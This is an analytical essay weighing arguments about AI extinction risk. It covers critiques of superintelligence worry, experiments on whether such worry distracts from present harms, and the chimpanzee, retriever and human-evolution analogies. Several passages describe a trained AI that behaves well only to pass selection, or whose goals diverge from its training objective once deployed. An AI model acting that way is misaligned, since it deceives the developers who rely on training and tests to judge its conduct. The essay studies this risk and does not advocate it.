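The policy also depends on having an expert consensus to defer to. Unlike archaeologists on Velikovsky, AI researchers don't agree about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading figures in the field, differ so much that at least one camp of experts must be fundamentally wrong. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who defers to that median has no grounds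 for refusing to consider the warnings.

### Religion, Batman and long chains of reasoning

Cegłowski's best-known charge is that belief in superintelligence resembles religion. He says believers expect an all-knowing, all-powerful being that will be either benevolent or the Devil. They say we must act now, and "of course, they need money!" He counts four promised routes to immortality: medical nanotechnology, brain scans, resurrection from other people's memories, and backup copies if we already live in a simulation. *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research", and a 2025 book was later accused of "theology".

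In MIRI's reply, Gray answers that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, but only medicine can do it, and we tell them apart by looking at the arguments and the results. Flood appeals are also urgent and ask for money. A better version of the charge is that a comforting belief needs extra checking because people would like to hold it whether or not it were true. Immortality is comforting, so this is a reason to distrust hopes about a kind superintelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to a warning that everyone may die.

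The prospect of saving the world can also attract people, though. Cegłowski complains that the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, while "no one wants to be Robin". Gray replied that he wanted more people working on the problem, whoever got the credit, and hoped that in ten years it would feel like normal research. To some extent it now does, since some of the work is done at the AI Security Institute, a government office staffed by civil servants, whom few people see as heroes.

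Cegłowski uses "grandiosity" to mean multiplying enormous numbers of future people by tiny probabilities until nothing else seems worth doing. He remembers communist governments excusing present misery in much the same way, by pointing to the better world to come. Gray answers a slightly different complaint. He says we should start out doubting that we live at a pivotal time. But such times have occurred, as when people invented agriculture, and he thinks enough evidence should convince us of another. He could have said that the case doesn't need tiny probabilities or unborn people. A 5% chance of losing the 8.1 billion people now alive is an expected loss of about 400 million. Cegłowski's complaint is a good one if the true probability is one in a billion, but we can only find that out by taking the inside view.

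The charge of megalomania is that people who expect an AI to take over the world will use this to justify taking it over first. Cegłowski's chief example of a believer who behaves like the AI he imagines was Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time. Gray doubted that people interested in AI safety were worse in this respect than other programmers. He added that nobody should set the budget for nuclear security by the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the chain reaction. Cegłowski chose his example well, because Altman went on to lead OpenAI, and a belief in superintelligence can clearly encourage people to build it. This makes the belief more consequential, but Gray is right that it doesn't make the belief less likely to be true.

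Finally, Cegłowski says the field rewards craziness, because people get credit for courage when they propose outlandish ideas. He also says that people who reach preposterous conclusions through long chains of abstract reasoning shouldn't run a culture. Gray concedes that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". He answers the charge of craziness by saying that researchers had engaged more with Bostrom's careful arguments than with those of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects to live forever.

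Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) more or less checked the claim about long chains in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the premises behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is real but small, and it hardly suggests a special weakness for long chains among pessimists.

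Koçak and colleagues also found that the two sides' disagreement about existential risk is mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and knowing about either man's character wouldn't settle those questions.

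### What the jokes are for

Cegłowski says he told the robot story to "vaccinate" his listeners, which describes well how a joke can work. A vaccine uses a weakened form of a disease to prepare the body to fight the real one. Similarly, an audience that has laughed at a weak version of the argument will be readier to laugh at the strong version.

His arguments give listeners reasons they can check, but his jokes make agreement embarrassing. After he warns a hall full of web developers against becoming "an AI weenie", anyone there who finds Bostrom persuasive would have to accept that label to say so. The embarrassment may protect a very persuadable person from a bad argument whose flaw he can't find, but it would put him off a sound argument just as effectively. Doctors vaccinate against diseases they already know to be harmful, whereas people still dispute whether Bostrom's argument is harmful.

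### How much should looking like a cult count?

Gray accepts that a weird or crankish appearance is evidence at first. He objects that such charges are too easy to level at correct but unusual views, as the Borlaug example illustrates. How much the appearance should count depends on two percentages that nobody has measured, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that 80% of false alarms come from people who look like a cult, and that 40% of true alarms do. Someone gives a warning a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then notices the robes. The likelihood ratio is 40/80, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 18 and the probability to about 5%. If we keep the same starting point and change the second percentage, we get:

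| False alarms that look cult-like | True alarms that look cult-like | Likelihood ratio | Probability after seeing the robes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.875 | 8.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |

Only the ratio of the two figures matters, so 8% and 4% would also give 5.3%. Cegłowski's argument works only if true alarms look much less cult-like than false ones, and he gives no reason to think they do.

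The same percentages also count against his argument when the people giving a warning look respectable. If 80% of false alarms and 40% of true ones look cult-like, then 20% of false alarms and 60% of true ones don't. An alarm is therefore three times as likely to come from respectable people if it is true as if it is false, and the 10% chance that it is true rises to 25%. Gray uses this point, saying that if we must go by appearances, they look "pretty good", and listing ten established researchers, including Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

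Gray prefers to judge the argument itself, but how well that works depends on how well the listener judges arguments. Suppose a good judge finds 90% of true warnings convincing and only 10% of false ones. If a warning convinces her, the likelihood ratio is nine, and her probability that it is true rises from 10% to 50%. If Alexander, reading about ancient history, finds 90% of both true and false arguments convincing, his ratio is one. He stays at 10% however brilliant the argument is, and the robes may be the only useful evidence he has.

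So Gray's reply doesn't help the persuadable people Cegłowski was worried about, but it does suit much of Cegłowski's actual audience, since web developers are better placed than most people to judge a claim about software. They could work out, for example, whether a program on a server needs a body to hire someone.

### Doomsdays that did not come

The robed visitors belong to a long tradition that Gray calls millenarianism, the belief that the world will soon change radically. He accepts that most millenarians were wrong and behaved self-destructively. Fears that sounded scientific have also turned out to be wrong. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, recall the fears of 1910 about what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet.

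This record is hard to learn from when the predicted event is extinction, because survivors can never observe such a forecast coming true. Suppose there are two kinds of planet, and each planet hears twenty warnings of extinction. Each warning has a 1 in 20 chance of being correct on the first kind, and a 1 in 1,000 chance on the second. About 36% of the first kind will survive all twenty warnings, and about 98% of the second. But historians on every surviving planet will have the same record of twenty false alarms, so they can't use it to work out which kind of planet they live on. Their survival may itself be some evidence that they live on the second kind, which survives more often, though philosophers disagree about whether to count it.

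Cegłowski runs into this difficulty in the opening story of his talk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worked out whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. "Since we're all attending this conference today," he says, we know that their answer was right. But if they had been wrong, no one would have been alive to hear about it. He also gives a better reason for trusting them, that they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

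He doesn't think anyone understands minds that well. He compares our knowledge of them to what alchemists knew about matter, and points out that when people did learn to turn one element into another, the gold they made was radioactive and one of the new metals they made could blow up a city. An alchemist who warned that the philosopher's stone might be dangerous would have been right, though for poor reasons. Such ignorance should make us doubt confident forecasts of doom, but it doesn't show that we are safe.

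Most failed prophecies predicted events, such as a UFO landing or a second coming, that would have left plenty of witnesses, so we would know if they had come true. Their record is therefore a good reason to think the robed visitors are probably wrong. It is much weaker evidence about how often technical warnings of human extinction are correct.

### Drains and cholera

Cegłowski also complains that the warning distracts people from present problems, an objection that would matter even if the warning were true. He quotes John Rich, who said that many of us will die of cholera if everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains". Cegłowski is concerned about problems such as surveillance, carelessly built automated systems and the power that both give to the people who run them. He imagines the bomb physicists worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forgot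 they were making nuclear weapons. By his own account, though, they did the calculation and carried on.

This argument has stayed popular. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously too, but that extreme optimism and pessimism both undermine effective governance. By contrast, Gray predicted that attention to one danger of AI would probably draw attention to the others.

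Agar and Vilaça call superintelligence a "charismatic" extinction threat, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's term for people who seem to have superhuman powers. They argue that Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, gets more concern than climate change, just as the Siberian tiger gets more than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's view that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one thing leaves less for the rest.

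They also distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, from extrinsic ones, such as a good film. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people risk worrying too much about superintelligence. As they acknowledge, a film can also bring worry about a neglected danger closer to the right level. To know whether a film has corrected people's worry or made it excessive, we need an estimate of the danger, and they say they offer none.

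The evidence for a finite pool of worry is mixed. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). They found little sign that the pandemic had displaced concern about the climate, as it should have displaced some if worry were strictly limited. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

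Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about existential risks. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact each would have.

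These were the effects of reading the existential headlines:

| Rating | Study | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
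| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will find some apparent effects by luck. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and there is no consistent sign that they made anyone less worried about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the distraction claim. Its P value narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. In every group of that third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

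Hoes wrote when announcing the results that people prioritise current threats "over sci-fi doom". *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that phrase obnoxious but accepts the finding, arguing that any bias the phrase revealed would have pushed the results the other way. The post is a good example of judging a speaker's evidence separately from her manner.

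The experiments measured only reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants also gave these ratings separately, so they could raise one without lowering another, whereas a legislator with limited time can't give one issue more attention without giving others less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

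Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction barely moves the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, says that such talk has produced no sustained mobilisation, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, talk of extinction can't be taking much public attention away from other issues.

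The best analysis of whether talk of extinction distracts institutions is by Swoboda and colleagues. They break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for it. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

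One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. On Cegłowski's outside view, that would count against the paper, but anyone can check what Newsom signed. A more serious weakness is that these facts don't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper also concedes some real trade-offs. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, may help with present harms and do nothing about existential ones. A government that spent the money on existential risks instead might be distracted or sensible, depending on how large each risk is.

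## Chimpanzee or golden retriever: the 2024 case against AI risk analogies

Cegłowski's cats and emus were a sceptic's animals, but people who worry about AI have plenty of their own. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argued that they should give up most of them. Barnett, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, collected ten comparisons that people had used to explain the danger. Here are five:

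- Stuart Russell said that building superintelligence is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves for ever.
- Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, compared predicting AI to predicting how octopuses will behave before any octopus exists, when we can study only their sea-snail ancestors.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the character an AI plays is not the AI, which is more like an unseen actress.
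- Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, recalled the sorcerer's apprentice and warned that we might not know when to turn a fast machine off until too late.
- Ezra Klein, a journalist, described programmers casting spells with no idea what will stumble through the portal.

Barnett complains that such comparisons suggest the speaker has a specific, credible model of AI, when often nobody has one. The listener comes away with a detailed picture whose details come from aliens or octopuses rather than from AI.

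Barnett also thinks speakers choose analogies for the image they evoke. His main example comes from Wiblin's podcast, 80,000 Hours, where Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming for years, but it "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is possible, but sees no strong reason to prefer one animal to the other if the aim is to show that misalignment is likely. He adds that people worried about AI quickly find the flaws in "AI is like a toaster" or "AI is like Google Maps", and should examine their own comparisons as strictly. He makes a similar complaint about comparisons between AI training and human evolution.

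Cotra's case is stronger in the full interview than in the excerpt. Wiblin brought up the sceptic's picture of AI as a tool that people have designed, and Cotra rejected it because people decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas developers find an AI through a search process they can't see into. Later she limited the chimpanzee comparison to the point that an AI could share our concepts without sharing our goals, just as chimpanzees and lion cubs probably understand objects much as we do but have impulses we don't share. She also called analogies "really leaky" and said that the field desperately needs good empirical tests, which is close to Barnett's view. But none of this answers his question, because a golden retriever probably understands objects much as we do too, and its impulses suit us fairly well.

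### Three uses, and a rule for the third

Barnett lists three uses for analogies: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and supplying an example from a reference class to establish a base rate. He doesn't object to the first two as long as nobody mistakes them for arguments. The third is an argument, but he considers it weak until someone makes it rigorous by deliberately looking for every relevant case, including those that don't fit the preferred image.

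Some arithmetic shows why his rule matters. Suppose that a fraction p of species turn on the people who raise them, and that a speaker who wants a frightening example knows about n species. The chance that she can find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If she knows twenty species, the chance that she can find such an example is about 88% when p is 10%, and almost 100% when p is 50%. Her example therefore favours the higher figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14. If she had instead picked one species at random and it had turned on its keepers, the ratio would be 5. The ratios differ only because of how she found the chimpanzee. Someone looking for a reassuring example will find the retriever just as reliably.

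The rule is hard to follow because someone has to decide which cases are relevant. One reader replied that the retriever was the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett answered that researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees selectively, whereas training does select AI systems for good behaviour. The reader was counting all animals and Barnett only those that people have bred, which gives very different base rates. To choose between them, we need to know why animals treat people as they do.

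### Breeding, upbringing and strength

A pet chimpanzee and a pet retriever both grow up in human homes. They differ in ancestry and strength, among other things, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing them.

Comparing hand-raised wolves with dogs helps separate the effects of breeding from those of upbringing. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) tested 16 hand-raised wolf cubs, 11 hand-raised puppies and 12 puppies raised by their mothers. The cubs behaved much like the hand-raised puppies when someone called them or asked them to sit for food, though the older cubs were slower to come. The clearest differences appeared when the animals had an object they could keep. In a fetching test, the wolves brought back a paper ball less often than the dogs, and four of the 16 wolves growled, snapped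 or showed other aggression when the experimenter tried to take it, while none of the 23 dogs did.

The two groups of dogs behaved alike, so the puppies didn't need intensive handling to become manageable. This suggests that breeding matters more than upbringing, although the samples were small and wolves may mature at a different pace. Today's wolves also probably descend from animals that survived by avoiding people, so comparing them with dogs may exaggerate the effects of domestication.

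Humans have raised many chimpanzees but have not bred them the way they bred dogs. According to *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* (Freeman and Ross, 2014), many pet chimpanzees eat at the table and wear clothes until they become too large and dangerous to keep at home. This supports Cotra's argument better than her stories of chimpanzees attacking the people who raised them, because those stories leave out the chimpanzees that didn't attack.

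Freeman and Ross watched 60 chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries, including 36 former pets and performers. Those that had lived mainly with people as infants later spent 2.4% of their time grooming others, compared with 8.6% for those raised mainly among chimpanzees. Aggression didn't differ between the groups, but the observers saw almost none in any of them, and the animals were living with other chimpanzees. The study therefore can't show whether a human upbringing makes a chimpanzee safer for people.

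Breeding doesn't make every golden retriever gentle. *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers* (Alex, Gennotte and colleagues, 2025) used owners' answers about 1,343 dogs. The large majority showed no aggression towards their owners or strangers, but a minority did. Genetic differences accounted for roughly half of the variation in aggression towards other dogs, with a wide margin of error. If an AI developer misjudges a model, the result may be a million bad copies rather than one bad dog, because, as Wiblin pointed out, a company can run that many copies of a model.

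The evidence for the chimpanzee's reputed strength is mixed. In the pulling test described in *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes*, five chimpanzees did almost twice as well as 42 humans on average. *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* cites an older study that found no difference in absolute strength, though studies consistently find that chimpanzee muscle is stronger for its weight. Strength affects how bad an attack will be and whether the owner can stop it, but it doesn't necessarily make an animal more likely to attack.

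The comparison with a superintelligence built by methods like today's looks like this:

| Feature | Pet chimpanzee | Golden retriever | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for its conduct towards people | No | Yes, over many generations | Yes, through training |
| Early contact with people | Grows up in a home | Grows up in a home | Learns from human writing |
| Can overpower its keepers | Often | Rarely | Probably |
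| Better than its keepers at planning | No | No | Yes, by definition |
| Could behave well just to pass selection | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possibly |

Barnett is right that training an AI is much more like breeding dogs than adopting a wild animal's baby, because developers repeatedly adjust a model towards behaviour that people approve of. Cotra herself said that producing an AI felt like "breeding or raising". But the chimpanzee is more like AI in terms of power. Each of them chose an animal that resembles AI in the respect that suited their case.

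Horses and cattle combine the two features. People have bred them for thousands of years, and they can still kill their handlers. Most never do, which favours Barnett. But a farmer relies on a fence as well as a bull's good nature, and the fence works because he is better at planning than the bull. None of the animals in these analogies is better at planning than its keepers, so none can show what happens when the keepers lose that advantage.

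Breeding also works on dogs partly because dogs don't understand it. A breeder can choose not to breed an aggressive puppy, and no puppy behaves gently in order to be chosen. According to the episode notes from 80,000 Hours, Cotra worries that AI models with three different kinds of motive could produce the same output in training and then behave very differently in use. Training selects for the behaviour, whatever the motive. If a model understands its situation well enough to behave well just to pass, the process that made dogs gentle might produce an AI that only seems gentle.

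Neither the chimpanzee analogy nor the retriever analogy shows how likely that is. The wolf cubs do suggest what to test, since they seemed most like dogs when nobody was trying to take anything from them. Tests in which a model has nothing to lose could miss a similar difference in its behavior. That is a reason to run tests in which it has something to lose, but it isn't evidence of how those tests will turn out.

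### The replies

Barnett offered his own account of AI, which he labelled a "deliberately evocative picture" rather than an argument. He expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and shaped by people to fill human-shaped roles. He expects them to learn from our data, and to assist us, work with us and offer friendship to hundreds of millions of people while regulation grows.

One reader objected that the passage brought in an analogy with children. The reader said that if it had opened with incomprehensible alien minds instead, the idea of them being everywhere and constantly interacting with us would have sounded alarming. Barnett replied that he had meant to be evocative and added a short paragraph to make this clearer.

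Another reader thought that AIs would be alien but agreed with everything in Barnett's picture except the claim that our engineering will directly determine how AIs behave. This may be the most useful reply, because if people who picture aliens and people who picture well-raised children mostly expect the same facts, those facts don't favour either picture. The remaining dispute is about one literal claim that researchers can test. Betley's experiment with insecure code is evidence against a strong version of that claim, since it produced hostility that nobody had trained for.

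Barnett had also called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". David Manheim answered that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that calling it "straightforward" tacitly assumes that straight lines make better forecasts than curves. He is right that extrapolation is a kind of comparison, since it treats the future as resembling the recent past. But it compares AI with earlier AI built by similar methods, and its mistakes soon come to light because anyone can check a 2024 trend line against the results in 2026. The chimpanzee comparison made no dated prediction. Extrapolation becomes less reliable as systems grow less like those that set the trend, and a superintelligence would be very unlike them.

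The reader who had noticed the children also defended open analogies. When a speaker says outright that AI is like a chimpanzee, this reader argued, listeners know which assumptions to attack, whereas associations buried in technical-sounding prose are harder to find. RobertM, another reader, added that analogies help people find their disagreements quickly because they pack so much into a few words. That happened here when a few exchanges about chimpanzees and dogs led to selective breeding, which is a real issue for AI training. But this only works when listeners can reply, which a podcast's audience can't do.

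Another objection was that an analogy should be judged only on the specific point it makes. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose had compared language models to mattresses. On this view, an unrelated difference, such as the fact that nobody can sleep on a language model, does not refute the comparison, and it makes no sense to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall.

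Barnett answered that people in the circles where he discusses AI object far more when he compares it to domestic animals than when someone compares it to aliens. That would be unfair even if every objection were sound, because it leaves the alien comparison less tested. But the reader's standard is a good one. By that standard, Cotra's chimpanzee analogy supports her point that a mind can share our concepts without sharing our impulses, but it does not show that a trained AI will probably turn on us.

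Several readers worried about what would happen if people took Barnett's advice. One warned that if people meet even slight disapproval for using a form of argument, they mostly stop using it, including where it would have helped. Barnett never asked for a ban, as his title makes clear, but he wrote that "we should largely stop relying on analogies in the first place". His three uses also leave out suggesting something to investigate, which is how the wolf cubs analogy helps.

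Barnett has continued to use analogies himself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables, then compare a moderately powerful AI to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. The comparison effectively makes one point, that power comes in degrees.

Chris Leong thought that "uniform disarmament" would be a losing strategy because most people need something concrete. He suggested that speakers present their own analogy alongside a plausible rival, then explain why theirs is better or where AI falls between the two. This is easy to do, and it would have put the retriever beside the chimpanzee from the start. But the speaker still chooses the pair, and AI may not fall between them. Chimpanzees and retrievers, for example, are both worse at planning than their owners, so nothing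 between them resembles a superintelligence.

### When an analogy becomes policy

Analogies have more serious consequences when officials and judges adopt them. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI and noted what each one encourages policymakers to think about. For example, calling AI a "black box" draws attention to whether anyone can explain its decisions, and calling it a weapon, to proliferation.

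Maas's clearest example predates the current debate. For more than a decade, the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This, he says, enlarged the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and influenced how international law applies to hacking. The word was surely not the only cause, since the armed forces would have had to defend their networks anyway. But calling connected computers a domain of conflict makes them sound like the military's responsibility.

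Courts often can't avoid analogies, because much legal reasoning consists of comparing new cases with old ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which AI appears as a tool subject to product liability, as infrastructure subject to safety rules, or as an intermediary subject to the rules for online platforms. Maas gives the example of Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might share some of that protection if judges decide that the chatbot resembles a search engine, but could be liable for its false or unlawful statements if they decide that it creates its own content.

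Traditional common-law rules treat chimpanzees and retrievers differently. The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does however careful he was, while a dog's owner is often liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous. A legislature that thought of AI as a chimpanzee might therefore make developers pay for any damage, and one that thought of it as a retriever might hold them liable only once they knew a system was dangerous. Neither should base its rule on the analogy, because the better rule depends on how often AI systems cause harm and whether their developers can prevent it.

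Maas reports that in a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. A majority of the second group still favoured law-and-order responses, but it was a smaller majority. A metaphor that shifts opinion that much could decide a close vote.

Some analogies are useful in policy even when the two cases are not much alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that writers often use the comparison with nuclear technology in ways that don't depend on similarity. For instance, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, but it would do the same for bad ones.

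## Does human evolution show what trained AI will want?

The comparison with human evolution has been the most influential of those Barnett objected to, because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will have goals very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

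Evolution is their main illustration of how this could happen. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving descendants, yet hardly anyone's main goal is to have as many as possible. People want sweet and fatty food, sex, friends and status, which tended to help our ancestors leave descendants. But today the same desires can lead people to eat ice cream, which is richer in sugar and fat than almost anything their ancestors ate, and to use contraception to have sex without having children. An observer who knew only that selection favoured reproduction could hardly have predicted either habit.

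The analogy matches the two cases like this:

| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its measured error |
| Reproductive fitness | The training objective, such as a score from an automated grader |
| Desires that led to children in the ancestral world | Goals that lead to high scores in training |
| Modern life, with supermarkets and contraception | Situations that training did not include |

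The warning comes from the last row. An AI might score well in training because of goals that stop matching the objective once the AI has more options.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make this argument without evolution, in online material quoted by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might instead come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the reward for painting it doesn't favour one over another. This argument describes a mechanism, so people can examine it directly, whether or not they accept the analogy with evolution.

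### What fits into 775 megabytes

Barnett and colleagues accept that selection and gradient descent both adjust something step by step according to an objective. They think the similarities basically stop there, because selection can change only the genome. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

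An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome holds about one bit for every 16,000 of them. Genes can't specify the connections one by one. They specify how to grow a brain and what it will find rewarding, and the brain learns the rest. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network of its own. Anyone who did that should expect some surprises in the final network, but they would be weak evidence of what happens when developers train a network directly.

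This is a good objection to the ice cream example, but it doesn't answer the barn argument. Gradient descent can adjust every connection in the barn painter, but it has no basis for selecting a love of red barns over a love of approving looks if both produce the same brushstrokes and the same score. Direct access to the connections lets developers control behaviour in training much more finely than evolution could, but they can control goals only to the extent that different goals produce different behaviour.

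### Was the modern human ever "deployed"?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has written several critiques of the analogy, objects to its last row. An AI company trains a model and then puts it to use, but a modern person wasn't trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to ours. Her brain started learning at birth, in a world that already had ice cream, and she came to like it by eating it. Pope sees ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data. On his view, their different tastes are unsurprising and don't show that a trained system's goals go astray when its surroundings change.

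Pope is right about individual people, but the inherited system that makes sugar rewarding did carry over from the old environment to the new one. It had worked well enough for a very long time, then began to reward the wrong things when food became cheap. Its nearest counterpart in AI is the process that assigns rewards during training, which might also work well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. Pope's objection therefore moves the worry from the trained model to the process that rewards it.

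He also disputes a different lesson that people draw from evolution, known as the "sharp left turn". Human abilities shot up once people could pass on what they had learned, while our genes barely changed, so an AI's abilities might similarly leap ahead of its good behaviour. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope replies that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to recover. They do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses geometrically more computing power than the one before. If each uses *k* times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used

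1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + … = 1/(k − 1)

of what the new one uses. With *k* at 10, that is a ninth, so even perfect reuse of all past training would add only about 11%. This makes one kind of sudden jump unlikely. It has no bearing on the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, which comes from AI doing research.

If a person's own life is the relevant training run, childhood learning may be a better analogy for AI training than evolution. Barnett and colleagues argue that it is, because gradient descent and human learning both work directly on the connections that produce behaviour, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for." They give the example of a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, and who will very probably think so too.

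Upbringing predicts people's moral opinions fairly well, but it predicts their conduct less reliably. Medieval Christians who knew that the church condemned interest devised contracts that collected it under other names. Children are also shaped by inherited traits, such as a concern for what other people think of them. The hand-raised wolf cubs had plenty of human company but were still less willing than puppies to give up a paper ball. A language model has no such inheritance, although it absorbs something from human writing. Most of what we know about upbringing also concerns people who never became much more powerful than those who raised them.

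Evolution and learning within a lifetime may not be entirely separate either. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Re-biologizing RL* that evolutionary processes could plausibly operate inside a living brain over one lifetime. If they do, calling AI training "learning" rather than "evolution" does less to show what trained AI will want than it seems to.

### Foresight and its limits

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a simpler objection in his review of the book. He argued that AI developers will be trying to get good behaviour in situations beyond those in training, whereas evolution had no aim of making humans care about reproduction in unfamiliar surroundings. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made the same point and four others in his own review. He puts the chance that ordinary training will avoid catastrophic misalignment at 70%, and the overall chance of an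 existential catastrophe from misalignment at 2.6%, a risk he considers dire.

In his reply to both reviewers, Harms agrees that foresight is an important difference and that "there's some hope in it". But he doesn't see the companies using it as they should, and he doubts that anyone can prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet. He imagines an uploaded human mind that has edited itself until it only wants to do accounting. He says almost nothing in a language model's training covers how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives involved condoms. This is too pessimistic, because models are trained on science fiction, where uploaded minds are common. They can also apply general principles to cases that weren't in their training, which genes couldn't do with condoms.

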